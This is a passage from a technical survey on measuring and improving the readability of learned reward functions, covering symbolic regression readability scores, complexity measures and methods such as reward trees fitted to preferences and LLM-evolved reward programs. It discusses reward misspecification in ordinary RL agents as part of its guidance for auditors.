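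Adding another variable to a sum adds two nodes and one operation, which lowers the readability score by 0.9 points. Putting a sine around a term lowers it by 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if the term is already a sine or a root, which is about as much as adding nine or ten variables to a sum.

The score is only a rough guide. When Virgolin and colleagues predicted each data point from a formula fitted to the other 72, they got an R² of 0.545, so the four counts explain about half the variation. The linear form also becomes implausible outside the survey's range. A sum of 36 variables would score 47, the same as the nested formula above, but it has 71 nodes, and a tree of depth four has at most 31. Both nine-node formulas are also slightly out of range, because the sum has five variables and the nested formula has a depth of six. The exact size of the gap between them is therefore an extrapolation,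 though the gap is probably real.

The score may also not carry over to an audit. The respondents volunteered after an email to university departments or a post on Twitter or Reddit's CasualMath forum, so they were probably more comfortable with formulas than most people. They read random formulas rather than ones evolved to fit something. The variables were bare symbols such as x₁, so respondents couldn't use knowledge of what they stood for, as an auditor would when reading "speed" or "distance to the nearest person". The score also combines both kinds of question, but an auditor who wants to know whether a reward is bounded cares mostly about decomposability and might accept a formula whose exact values are tedious to compute.

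### Searching with the score instead of size

Virgolin and colleagues then used the score inside GP. They evolved formulas for 13 datasets, minimising error while either maximising the readability score or minimising size, and ran each version 50 times per dataset. On training data, the most accurate formulas from the score-guided runs had significantly lower errors than those from the size-guided runs on all but one dataset. Fewer differences were significant on test data, though most still favoured the score.

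Two of the datasets show what the search gave up for this accuracy. The figures are medians near the accurate end of each Pareto front, and always predicting the average would give an error of 1.

| Dataset | Second objective | Nodes | Points lost on the score | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | Score | 9 | 4.7 | 0.287 |
| Boston housing | Size | 4 | 7.4 | 0.338 |
| Airfoil noise | Score | 13 | 5.5 | 0.519 |
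| Airfoil noise | Size | 5 | 2.3 | 0.586 |

On the housing data, the score led to longer formulas with fewer sines, exponentials and logarithms, as it should. The difference in test error just missed statistical significance. On the airfoil data, the score-guided formulas were more accurate, but also longer and less readable by the score's own measure. The comparison matched formulas by their position on the front, not by readability, so part of the accuracy gain came from accepting more complex formulas.

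Virgolin and colleagues attribute the better search to diversity. A score with four components takes more distinct values than a node count, so more formulas can coexist without one dominating another. This helps the search but has nothing to do with how readable the formulas are. They judged the evolved formulas by eye and found them "arguably" more interpretable, but did not show them to new respondents.

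### Learning what one person finds readable

An average over 334 people may not suit any particular auditor. *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) introduced ML-PIE, a system that learns during the run which formulas its user finds interpretable. It shows the user two evolving formulas at a time, and the user clicks on the more interpretable one. A small neural network learns from these clicks to rank formulas using six counts: the four from the survey, plus the number of constants and the number of distinct variables. GP uses the network's output as its second objective. The network is in effect a reward model trained on preference pairs, except that it rates formulas instead of an agent's behaviour. To reduce the number of clicks needed, the system shows the user the formulas about which the network is least certain.

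The 61 users were engineering students working with data on Boston house prices and German credit risk. Each run took about ten minutes. The networks then ranked about 9,000 formulas. On the scale used to compare the rankings, 0 means identical and 1 is what random orders would give. On average, two users' networks differed by 0.13, while a user's network differed from the survey score by 0.20 and from plain size by 0.25. Some pairs of users disagreed much more. However, every network had started from the survey score, which may have made the networks more alike than the students were.

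At the end, the students compared formulas of similar accuracy without knowing which method had produced them. They had no clear preference among fairly simple formulas. Among more complex ones, they preferred those from their own run to those evolved for small size by about 20 percentage points on the house-price data, but preferred those evolved for small size by about 7 points on the credit data. Virgolin and colleagues attribute this difference to the formulas themselves, since even the more complex ones for credit risk were mostly sums and differences. Size is therefore a reasonable stand-in for readability if the search can use only simple operations, but a poor one if it can also use sines, logarithms and similar functions. Whoever evolves a reward formula chooses these operations in advance, and so determines how well size will reflect readability.

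A follow-up seems to weaken the case for personal tuning. *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models* (Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues, 2024) replaced the six counts with more general descriptions of a formula's tree, so that the method would work on other kinds of program. In a blind comparison, users who had given little feedback tended to prefer predefined formulas to those tailored to them. Learning from richer descriptions takes more clicks, even when users are asked about the most uncertain formulas. An auditor who reads one reward function a month would probably be better off with a fixed score.

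In the 2021 experiment, the students also judged formulas without knowing what the variables meant, and nobody asked them to explain what a formula did. They chose the formula that looked simpler, which may not be the one they would have understood better.

### Measuring how a formula behaves

Other measures assess the function a formula computes rather than how the formula is written. Sambo, Azad and colleagues (2021) review several of these measures in *Evolving Simple and Accurate Symbolic Regression Models via Asynchronous Parallel Computing* and give examples of why size is not enough. The expression 9x + 6x + 3x + 2x + x has 17 nodes but its graph is a straight line, while sin(x) has only two nodes and its graph is curved. Similarly, sin(9x) fluctuates far more than sin(2x), although both are the same size.

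The **order of nonlinearity** is the degree of the polynomial needed to approximate a formula closely. For x between −1 and 1 and an error of at most 0.01, a straight line needs degree 1, sin(2x) needs degree 5 and sin(9x) needs degree 13. The measure therefore reflects how much a formula oscillates, which a node count does not. However, the procedure for minimising it requires formulas with second derivatives everywhere, which rules out those that take a maximum or contain an if-condition. Reward functions often do both, for instance to give a bonus once a robot reaches its goal.

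Researchers have used the term **functional complexity** for several measures of this kind that are easier to compute. One estimates, for each variable, how much the function's slope changes between neighbouring data points, then averages the results. Another counts pairs of training points that are close together but get very different outputs. This count would interest an auditor beyond measuring complexity, because a reward that jumps between nearly identical situations may be a mistake or an opening for reward hacking. However, it only covers situations in the data.

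**Evaluation time** is how long a computer takes to run the formula on the data. Sambo and colleagues timed random expressions of 10 to 300 nodes, generated from four sets of operations. At the same running time, expressions made of additions and subtractions could be more than twice as large as those made of sines and cosines. Evaluation time reflects both the length of a formula and how long each operation takes, so no one has to set weights for the operations. It does not distinguish sin(2x) from sin(9x), since both take the same steps. The timings also varied until Sambo and colleagues locked the processor's speed and stopped all background services.

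In *Data-Informed Model Complexity Metric for Optimizing Symbolic Regression Models*, Haut, Huang and Alessio (2025) ask how complex a formula should be for a given dataset. They estimate the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent quantities needed to describe how the inputs vary. A dataset with temperatures in both Celsius and Fahrenheit has two columns but an intrinsic dimension of one. They then compute the formula's matrix of second derivatives at three data points, average the three matrices and take the rank, which counts the independent directions in which the function curves. The rank is 0 for x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and 1 for sin(x). They consider a formula suitable if its rank is within one standard deviation of the average of twelve estimates of the data's dimension.

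The next table shows four of these measures for a few short formulas. The polynomial degrees are for inputs between −1 and 1 and an error of at most 0.01.

| Formula | Nodes | Survey score | Polynomial degree | Directions of curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9x + 6x + 3x + 2x + x | 17 | 71.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 21x | 3 | 78.0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ × x₂ | 3 | 78.0 | 2 | 2 |
| sin(2x) | 4 | 73.9 | 5 | 1 |
| sin(9x) | 4 | 73.9 | 13 | 1 |

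The top two rows are the same function, so their measures of behaviour are identical, but the clumsy version does worse on size and the survey score. Only the polynomial degree differs between the two sines. The number of curved directions is the least useful column for a reader. The nested formula from the beginning of this section curves in two directions, just as x₁ × x₂ does, because its rank doesn't depend on how strongly or often the function bends.

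### Size and overfitting

The evidence on whether smaller programs overfit less is also mixed. Sambo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which smaller expressions did not reliably do better on new data, and in one study lower functional complexity didn't reliably help either. Penalising more elaborate statistical measures of complexity has produced formulas that were smaller and did better on new data than those of standard GP, but these measures take a lot of computation and tuning.

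In one experiment, formulas raced to enter the population. Each could compete for a place as soon as the computer finished evaluating it, so quick formulas got in earlier and had more time to breed. Accuracy alone decided which formula won the place. On all six test problems, the race produced formulas that were more accurate on new data than those from standard GP or from double tournament, in which the smaller program won 70% of the size rounds. On the Boston housing data, the best formula from the race was about five and a half times as long as the best from double tournament, and its test fitness was 43% higher. On a dataset from a chemical plant, the best formula from the race was 66% shorter and its test fitness was 2% higher. Strong pressure on size had evidently made the housing formula too simple, and it had not produced the shorter formula that was available for the chemical data.

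Haut and colleagues worry about the same kind of underfitting. In a trial run with Pareto tournaments on accuracy and size, about 20% of the selected formulas were very simple and inaccurate. They then sorted the formulas on the Pareto fronts for 121 datasets by how well their curvature matched the data. The median test error, on a normalised scale, was 0.010 for formulas inside the target range, 0.021 for those within one dimension of it and 0.057 for the rest. This suggests a formula can be too simple for its data as well as too complex, though the target is imprecise. For datasets with 50 to 100 columns, the estimates of intrinsic dimension typically ran from 10 to 50.

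### Rewriting the formula before anyone reads it

Auditors can simplify an evolved formula before reading it. Algebra software can turn 9x + 6x + 3x + 2x + x into 21x, which is easier to interpret as well as shorter. With five terms, any coefficients that add up to 21 fit the data equally well, so it would be pointless to ask what the 6 means.

In practice, simplifying formulas can bring only small gains. Virgolin and colleagues tried to do it during evolution with SymPy, a standard algebra library, but running times increased dramatically. When they simplified only the final formulas on three datasets, the runs that had minimised size gained nothing on average, and the score-guided runs improved their scores by 8%. Formulas evolved under pressure on size apparently contain little that routine algebra can remove. The 2021 experiment with students deliberately skipped simplification, partly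 because the network would have learned from the counts of one formula while the student looked at a simplified version.

Ordinary simplifiers can also get stuck. For example, x × (y + 1) − x has seven nodes and equals x × y, but simplifying it requires first multiplying out the bracket, which lengthens the expression to nine nodes before the two x terms cancel. A simplifier that accepts only steps that shorten the formula never reaches x × y. Equality saturation avoids this by keeping every version. It applies all its rewriting rules repeatedly, adds each new form to a structure called an equality graph, and picks the shortest form at the end. The graph stays manageable because equivalent forms share their common parts. *rEGGression* (2025), a tool for exploring the results of symbolic regression, uses such graphs to store large sets of formulas compactly.

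A faster alternative is to simplify without requiring exact equivalence. Aldeia (2025), in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, stores subexpressions under a code computed from their outputs. Expressions with nearly the same outputs get the same code, so a shorter one can replace a longer one. Aldeia reports that this produces simpler and more accurate formulas. Unlike exact algebra, however, it can change what a formula computes outside the training data. If every angle in the training data is below 0.1, for example, x can replace sin(x), but at x = 3 the sine is 0.14 and the replacement gives 3. An agent that searches for high reward may well reach such inputs, so an auditor should know whether the simplification was exact and read the version that the agent will train on.

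### Choosing one formula from the Pareto front

A run with accuracy and size as separate objectives ends with a whole front of formulas, and somebody has to pick one. PySR, a widely used open-source library for symbolic regression, has a rule for this. It gives each formula on the front a score for how steeply the error, or loss, falls compared with the next smaller formula:

score = (ln(previous loss) − ln(loss)) / (size − previous size)

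By default, PySR then considers only formulas whose loss is at most 1.5 times the lowest on the front, and takes the one with the highest score. An invented front shows how this works:

| Size | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | – |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.458 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.173 |
| 15 | 0.16 | 0.037 |
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.006 |

The cut-off is 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.225, so PySR excludes the formulas with three and five nodes and returns the one with nine. Without the cut-off, it would return the five-node formula, whose loss is twice as high. The most accurate formula has 25 nodes, and its loss is a quarter lower than that of the nine-node formula.

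This rule could behave badly on preference data. A constant reward predicts 50% for every pair, which gives a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.69 per pair. If people's choices are so noisy that the best possible prediction is 75% for every pair, the lowest achievable loss is 0.56 and the cut-off is 0.84, so even the constant passes. With nothing excluded, the rule picks the steepest drop in loss, which often comes at a very short formula. This is arithmetic, not an experimental finding, but anyone who uses the default to choose a reward formula should check for it.

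Haut and colleagues propose their target range as another way to narrow the choice, so that users' expectations about complexity don't influence it. On one dataset they examined closely, the formulas in the range lay near the bend of the front, where adding nodes begins to bring little extra accuracy. An auditor may instead want to look at more formulas. *rEGGression* criticises Pareto fronts for hiding alternatives that narrowly miss them. If a ten-node formula is almost as accurate as the nine-node winner but uses different variables, the data don't settle which variables matter, and the auditor couldn't learn this from the front.

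### The price of a short formula

The accuracy lost by using a shorter formula depends on the data. In the 2021 runs that minimised size, the mean test error for Boston house prices rose by 8%, from 22.4 at the accurate end of the front to 24.2 in the middle. The share of wrong predictions on the credit data rose from 27% to 28%. These formulas all had at most 25 nodes, so the figures don't show how much more accurate a much larger model would have been.

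A strict size limit makes the search harder, because many of the most effective methods improve a model by adding to it. Some accurate GP methods produce formulas with hundreds to billions of components. *Improving Model-based Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression of Small Expressions* (Virgolin, Alderliesten and colleagues, 2019) improves the search itself, using a system called GP-GOMEA in which every program fills the same fixed tree template. In each generation, the system identifies statistically which positions tend to vary together, copies their contents from one program to another as a block, and undoes any copy that makes the program worse. On ten real datasets, GP-GOMEA beat traditional GP, and its small formulas were competitive with carefully tuned decision trees.

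Benchmarks now routinely report size next to accuracy. Aldeia updated SRBench, the best-known benchmark suite for symbolic regression, and compared 25 methods on it, including one that combined the thesis's own improvements. That method was on the Pareto front of accuracy and size. Several methods can be on the front at once, from very accurate to very compact, so the benchmark has no single winner. It also relies on node counts, which are a weak measure of readability. In *SRBench++*, de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues address this by having domain experts interpret the formulas, which is closer to what an auditor does but much harder to repeat for every new method.

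### Programs distilled from trained policies

The same difficulty arises when people try to read an agent's policy. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) started with neural networks that had already learned tasks such as controlling simulated robots and playing Atari games. They then trained about 40,000 simpler policies to imitate these networks, using four kinds of policy: linear formulas, decision trees, trees that test weighted sums of variables, and small neural networks. They used the time each policy takes to choose an action and the size of its program in bytes as proxies for simulatability.

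Running time and program size give different rankings of which policies are simplest. Decision trees choose actions faster than neural networks because a tree follows only one path from the root to a leaf, but the whole tree can take up more space than a network with a similar number of parameters. Running time is therefore closer to the work of checking one decision, while program size is closer to the work of reading the whole policy. No kind of policy had the best balance of simplicity and performance on every task. A small neural network did best at landing a simulated spacecraft, and a tree did best at Pong. In Seaquest, a game with 180 input variables, none of the simpler policies reached the target score.

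Kohler and colleagues argue that the running times support their method because the times match earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations or networks. But nobody read the 40,000 programs, so it is still unclear which measure is closer to a reader's experience.

For reward functions, the most useful lesson from Kohler and colleagues is that a measure of size should include the operations inside library calls. At first, their measurements were nearly identical for policies of the same kind, even when one had many times more parameters than another, because library calls hid most of the computation. The differences appeared only after they rewrote every policy as plain Python with each operation spelled out. Node counts have the same weakness. The cube of x is a single operation in the system that the students used, but it takes a tree of five nodes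 in a system that has only multiplication. A reward formula that calls a ready-made function for "distance to the nearest obstacle" also looks short, but an auditor who wants to know what the formula rewards has to read that function as well.

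## How compact reward functions have been learned

Researchers have learned compact reward functions for two reasons. Some already have a measure of success, such as a game score, and evolve a reward that helps an agent learn to score higher on it. Others have no such measure and fit a reward to people's preferences or demonstrations. Only the second kind of reward models what somebody wants. A reward evolved as a training signal can be short and effective but describe the task badly, so an auditor should find out what its designers built it for before interpreting the formula.

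### Rewards evolved to help an agent learn

Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, used GP to look for rewards that help an agent more than the obvious task reward does. Their test world, Hungry-Thirsty, is a closed six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. This allows 12 layouts, and the layout stays the same for an agent's whole lifetime. The agent should eat as much as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty. A drink removes thirst for one step, after which thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step. A meal removes hunger for one step. The fitness of a reward function is the number of steps that an agent trained on it spends not hungry, measured over a range of layouts.

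The obvious reward function rewards the agent only for not being hungry, although the agent has to drink before it can eat. A reward that also depends on thirst can encourage drinking from the start. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the aim as defining a new problem that is easier to learn and has a solution close to the original one. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the original reward would preserve the ranking of policies, but this approach can change it. An auditor who took the bonus for drinking as a sign that drinking was a goal would be wrong, because drinking does not count toward fitness.

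The search used PushGP, which evolves programs that work on stacks of data and can in principle express any computable function. Niekum compared the results with an earlier brute-force search over a small set of possible reward values. Given the same two inputs, hunger and thirst, GP found a better reward because it could use values between those in the set. Adding the agent's two coordinates as inputs made the final reward slightly better still, although this larger search lagged until around the tenth generation. Niekum also added two or four distractor variables, which were random whole numbers from 0 to 4 unrelated to the task, and these slowed the search relatively little.

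Niekum concludes from the fitness curve that evolution quickly learned to ignore the distractors. However, the curve doesn't show whether the programs still contained them, for instance inside inviable code. This would matter to an auditor, who would have to rule out each irrelevant variable in a formula.

In a note on Niekum and colleagues in an online bibliography of GP, Langdon describes the gains as statistically significant but apparently slight when the environment stays the same. They were larger when the environment changed or the agents had short lives. This makes sense, because an agent with plenty of time can learn the task from the obvious reward. Niekum mentions no cap or penalty on program size in his two-page account of the method.

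Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020) applied a similar idea to agents with neural network policies in *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, LISR, evolves reward trees built from arithmetic, trigonometric functions, maxima and minima, and simple conditions. They did restrict size, capping the trees at three "operational layers" to keep the number of operations low. A layer can evidently contain several operations, since the one reward they print nests them about ten deep.

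LISR runs two populations. In one, each member is a reward tree paired with a neural policy that trains on the tree's output. The other contains neural policies that get no reward for individual steps. Evolution changes their weights at random and keeps the policies that do well. Fitness in both populations is the total reward the environment gives over an episode, which LISR provides only when the episode ends. All the policies add their experience to a shared store, and the policies paired with reward trees train on it. After each generation, LISR ranks the policies from both populations together and picks a champion.

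Sheikh and colleagues tested LISR on four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a standard physics simulator, with 50 learners split evenly between the populations. LISR did much better than evolution alone on three, but evolution alone learned slightly faster on the fourth, a simple swimmer. Policies trained only on symbolic rewards did poorly on all four, though they slightly outdid Curiosity, a neural method for generating extra rewards, on three.

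The results for games were better. In two simple games, PixelCopter and Catcher, symbolic rewards alone were enough to reach the maximum score. (According to a figure caption, they solved the two harder games instead.) LISR also learned to score in simulated football. With three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, an established algorithm that received rewards at every step did better than LISR, though not by a wide margin.

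In the MuJoCo experiments, the combined system succeeded where the symbolic rewards alone failed, so its success doesn't show that the formulas describe the task. The champion may even come from the population that never trained on a formula. A reward tree's survival doesn't show that its formula describes the task either, since the tree could survive because it led its policy to try something useful, while the policy learned much of the rest from other learners' shared experience.

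Sheikh and colleagues count 22 operations in the reward printed for PixelCopter, while Curiosity's three networks have 5,634 parameters. The comparison is loose, because an operation is a step in a calculation and a parameter is a stored number, but the gap is large enough that this difference hardly matters. Sheikh and colleagues say they can't claim that the reward is interpretable, only that it is easier to parse than a network.

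### Reward trees fitted to preference pairs

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, fitted a compact reward to human preferences, using a decision tree instead of a formula and without using evolution. Each inner node of the tree compares one variable with a threshold, for example whether the distance to the goal is at least 5.84. Each leaf assigns a constant reward per step, so the total reward of a run is the sum, over all leaves, of the leaf's reward times the number of steps spent there. If the tree uses only two variables, the whole reward function can be drawn as a map of coloured rectangles.

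The method learns the tree in four stages:

1. **Value each run.** Least squares turns the recorded preferences into one number per run. The preference model is Thurstone's, which uses the normal curve where Bradley-Terry uses the logistic curve. The two often behave similarly in practice.
2. **Divide the value among the leaves.** The method assumes that every step of a run contributed equally to its value.
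3. **Grow the tree.** At each step the algorithm looks for the split that most reduces the squared error, until the tree reaches a maximum number of leaves.
4. **Prune it.** The algorithm undoes the splits one by one until a single leaf remains. It then keeps the size with the lowest value of loss + α × leaves, where the loss measures how badly the tree predicts the preferences.

Both a cap and an explicit penalty therefore limit the tree's size. The coefficient α is the penalty per leaf, much as c was the penalty per node in GP, and someone likewise has to choose its value by judgement. But the penalty applies only after the tree has grown, so it can't drive the search towards tiny trees early on. Pruning also compares trees of every size, so it can keep a split that becomes useful only together with the next one, whereas GP with lexicographic pressure may lose such pairs.

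Most of the problems come from the second stage, which gives each leaf a reward. It multiplies each run's value by the share of the run's steps spent in that leaf, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the total number of steps that all runs spend there. Suppose that a person cares only about time at the goal, and that run A spends eight of its ten steps there and run B three of its ten, so their values are 8 and 3. The goal leaf gets (0.8 × 8 + 0.3 × 3) / 11 = 0.66 per step. The leaf for everywhere else gets (0.2 × 8 + 0.7 × 3) / 9 = 0.41, although time spent there is worth nothing. The order of the leaves is still right in this example, but anything that regularly accompanies success will earn some reward.

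Bewley and Lecue tested the method on a pendulum, a lunar lander, a robot car driving to a goal, and FoodLava, a maze with food to reach and lava to avoid. Each test used 600 to 620 comparisons, which take a person about an hour. First they had a program answer the comparisons using each task's original reward, so they could check the outcome. Agents trained on the learned trees matched an agent trained on the original reward for the pendulum and the car, and did slightly worse on the other two tasks. The FoodLava tree had nine leaves. One rectangle of high reward extended a little too far, and some agents stopped just short of the food.

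When 62 people then answered the comparisons, the pendulum and lander agents did almost as well as before, but the maze and car agents did not. In the maze, the tree gave a large reward to the whole upper third. Most of the recorded runs that got that far had gone on to reach the food, so the method couldn't learn that the last step mattered.

The car best shows the benefit of a readable reward. The first two splits of its tree sensibly give the highest reward for being within 1.16 of the goal and a smaller one for being within 5.84. The remaining splits penalise the car for leaving a corridor around its starting line, and reward it for facing away from the goal if it stays inside. The car always starts facing right, and in most of the successful recorded runs the goal happened to lie straight ahead, so staying in the corridor correlated with success and the tree rewarded it. In one episode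 among the top tenth by learned reward, the car drove straight ahead with the goal behind it. Bewley and Lecue traced this behaviour to particular branches of the tree, which would have been harder with a neural reward model.

However, they did so after the agents had misbehaved. Someone who saw only the tree might well have noticed that it rewarded facing away from the goal. The penalty for leaving the corridor would be easier to excuse, because real roads also have edges.

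One remedy is to collect comparisons while the agent trains, so that a person can react to new mistakes. Bewley and Lecue tried this with one person on the maze and the lander. When they fixed the reward after 100 runs, the agents' learned reward kept rising while their true performance slowly fell. The lander's tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, so the agent crashed. When they spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, the tree penalised descending faster than 0.55, and the landings became softer. True performance in both tasks then nearly matched that of an agent trained on the original reward.

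*Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) keeps the same four stages. It also discusses a simpler loss that counts only whether the model predicts the right choice in each pair, ignoring how strong the preference is. This kind of fitness measure suits lexicographic pressure.

### Reward programs fitted to demonstrations

Readable reward functions can also be learned from demonstrations. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (2021), a person writes a sketch of the reward program with some parts left blank, along with constraints that the finished program must satisfy. The learner fills in the blanks from expert demonstrations. The sketch largely determines the program's length, so the method hardly needs parsimony pressure, but whoever writes the sketch has to know the structure of the reward in advance.

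Using evolution doesn't guarantee a readable reward function. *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) evolves the structure and connections of a neural network that estimates the reward. *Genetic Imitation Learning by Reward Extrapolation* (2023) instead applies crossover and mutation to the demonstrations to produce a larger set of ranked examples, then uses an existing method to fit the reward to them.

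*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), developed at Apple, evolves reward functions as readable Python programs. It starts from expert demonstrations and a set of other states, usually from an agent acting at random. A large language model writes the first candidates. To mutate a program, the language model receives its code, examples of states that the program scores badly and the scores it gave them, and writes a corrected version. This mutation is much better informed than the random subtree of ordinary GP. Fitter programs are more likely to become parents, and only the best stay in the population.

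The fitness of a reward function r is:

f(r) = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over other states

where D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s)), and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's policy gives to the action taken. D is close to 1 when the reward is high and close to 0 when it is very low. Suppose that π(a|s) is 0.5 throughout. A reward of 2 for every expert state and −2 for every other state has a fitness of −0.07 − 0.24 = −0.31, while a constant reward of 0 has a fitness of −0.41 − 1.10 = −1.50. So GRACE has an answer to the objection that a constant zero is compatible with any behaviour, because a constant can't separate the expert's states from the rest.

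This formula has no term for size, so two programs that return the same values have the same fitness even if one is ten times as long. The prompts may encourage growth, since Sapora and colleagues ask for modular code with reusable functions that the model can extend later. When the language model wrote a single reward for many tasks, it created many new functions in early generations, then mostly reused existing ones after about the tenth. Reusing functions makes a program easier to follow than repeating code, but nothing in the selection process removes functions that are no longer useful.

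GRACE has an optional outer loop in which an agent trains on the best reward found so far. GRACE then adds the states the agent visits to the negative examples and continues the search. This could detect a reward that an agent has learned to exploit. Sapora and colleagues used this loop only in MuJoCo, with ten rounds of new data. In the other experiments, the negative examples stayed fixed throughout.

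BabyAI is a set of grid-world tasks with instructions such as "go to the red ball". Given eight expert runs per task, GRACE learned rewards that scored every expert state above every negative one, including on held-out data. The next table gives the success rates of agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on either the true reward or GRACE's. GAIL, a neural imitation method, had 2,000 expert runs per task.

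| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors in order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Open a door at a given location | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Go to an object in a larger room | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Place an object between two others | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Sort two balls into two rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Many tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

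GRACE's rewards could beat the true one because the true reward is given only for success, while GRACE's are also given for progress. The most informative failure was opening the matching door, where the learned reward separated the test states perfectly but the agent trained on it succeeded only 35% of the time. An agent can learn this task fairly well, as the 0.79 shows, so a perfect score on recorded states is evidently weak evidence that a reward will guide an agent that starts from scratch. Sapora and colleagues chose this task and the two below it in the table because they were new and so couldn't have been in the language model's training data. GRACE didn't beat the true reward on any of the three.

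Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE in MuJoCo with two language models. On the one-legged Hopper, the better of the two reached an average return of 2,143, compared with 2,212 for training on the true reward. On the Humanoid, the most complex robot, the better of the two reached 5,921, compared with 6,455 for the true reward and 6,521 for GAIL with 200 expert runs. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model struggles to interpret long arrays of numbers. They also acknowledge that code is poorly suited to inputs such as images. One remedy they propose is to let the program call a trained image classifier. The reward code would still look short, but an auditor would again have to rely on a neural network.

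Some of the errors were omissions. For the two doors, GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the order of opening, and for sorting the balls it sometimes checked that the agent had picked up and dropped both, but not where it had dropped them. Such rewards can fit every example used to learn them. Sapora and colleagues say that a relevant negative example easily fixes them, but first somebody has to notice the omission or an agent has to encounter it by chance in the outer loop.

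Two of the published rewards show that length alone is a poor measure of readability. The reward for setting a timer on an Android phone runs to about 220 lines, most of which find the time on the screen. It has descriptive function names and a comment explaining that typing the right digits counts as success even if the timer hasn't started. The Hopper reward has only 14 added or subtracted terms, but its inputs are features identified by number rather than name.

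The comments in the Hopper reward are also unreliable. One describes a bonus for negative values of feature 0, but the code adds 2 × min(0, feature 0), which is a penalty when the feature is negative. Together, all the terms with that feature contribute −2.5 to the reward at a value of −1 and −2 at +1, and their sum is highest at zero. The search did not penalize the incorrect comment because fitness depends only on what the code returns. An auditor of a reward written by a language model should therefore check the code without relying on its comments.

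### Rewards judged by the agents they produce

Several other systems use language models to evolve reward programs, but judge each program by training an agent on it. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) uses human judges. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions per generation for seven generations, and an agent trains on each. People then watch pairs of videos of the agents, 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better behaviour or declare a tie. Their choices give each reward function an Elo rating, as in chess, which serves as its fitness. They can also tick boxes to say what they liked or what needs work, and GPT-4 is given this feedback when it changes one component of a reward function or combines components from two.

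REvolve has preference pairs and uses something close to GP, but it doesn't fit the reward to the pairs. People compare videos of trained agents, and no step checks whether the reward would give the preferred video a higher total. A reward might produce a well-liked driver and still give absurd scores to other people's driving. REvolve falls between the two aims of this section because it uses human preferences to select the reward, but the reward doesn't model those preferences.

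In a final comparison with new judges, the method's driving agent had an Elo rating of 1,575, against 1,586 for a human driver and 1,397 for an agent trained on an expert's reward. On the usual Elo scale, this means that people would prefer the evolved agent to the one trained on the expert's reward about 74% of the time. One generation of driving agents took about 50 hours on 16 large processors, so Hazra and colleagues could repeat each experiment only twice.

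REvolve has no size term in its fitness either. GPT-4 writes each reward as a sum of components and decides how many to include. A new reward enters a subpopulation if its rating is at least the subpopulation's average, regardless of its length.

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human judges with a measure of task performance and divides the work among three roles, all played by a language model. The Explorer looks for new kinds of reward, the Guardian makes cautious repairs, and the Evolver combines good rewards. All three can draw on a pool of the five best rewards. On six simulated robot tasks, R2E's average score was 2.49, on a scale where a reward for success alone scores 0 and a reward written by experts scores 1. A version of REvolve without human judges scored 1.85.

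A new reward enters R2E's pool only if it outperforms the worst one there, regardless of its length. Chang and colleagues prompt the Guardian for "clarity, simplicity", a verbal form of parsimony pressure, but they also tell it to rescale ineffective terms instead of deleting them, which works against that pressure. In their example of two robot hands lifting a pot, the first reward has three terms and the Explorer's later version has five. The first reward never led to success, so this growth wasn't bloat, but selection on performance alone can't show whether both new terms were necessary.

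*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) evolves a reward program together with a program that determines what the agent observes. An auditor would have to read both, because the same reward can lead to different behaviour if the agent can't observe what the reward depends on.

### What restrains size

The clearest example of an explicit penalty is *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025), which evolves policies rather than rewards. Each policy is an ordered list of rules, and each rule has one or more conditions, or predicates, such as "velocity greater than 0". The agent takes the action of the first rule whose conditions all hold. Fitness is the average return minus λ times the total number of predicates, and the user also sets a maximum number of rules. In GP terms, this is a linear penalty plus a cap.

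The resulting policies are short. One rule with two predicates balanced a pole on a cart with a perfect score of 500. Five rules with seven predicates drove an underpowered car out of a valley with an average return of −88.7. Three rules with seven predicates swung up a two-part pendulum with an average return of −75.1. Neural networks trained for comparison scored 500, −108.2 and −94.2 on the same tasks.

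Even so, the printed policies contain rules that do nothing. The car's third rule applies to every position above 0.30, and its fourth to every position below 0.60. Together they cover all positions, so the agent can never reach the fifth rule. The fourth rule chooses the same action as the default at the end of the list, so it is unnecessary too. The remaining rules come close to a single instruction to push in the direction the car is already moving. The pendulum's second rule contains the same condition twice, and its third rule again chooses the default action. Deleting the useless parts would leave five predicates for the car and four for the pendulum, without changing any decisions.

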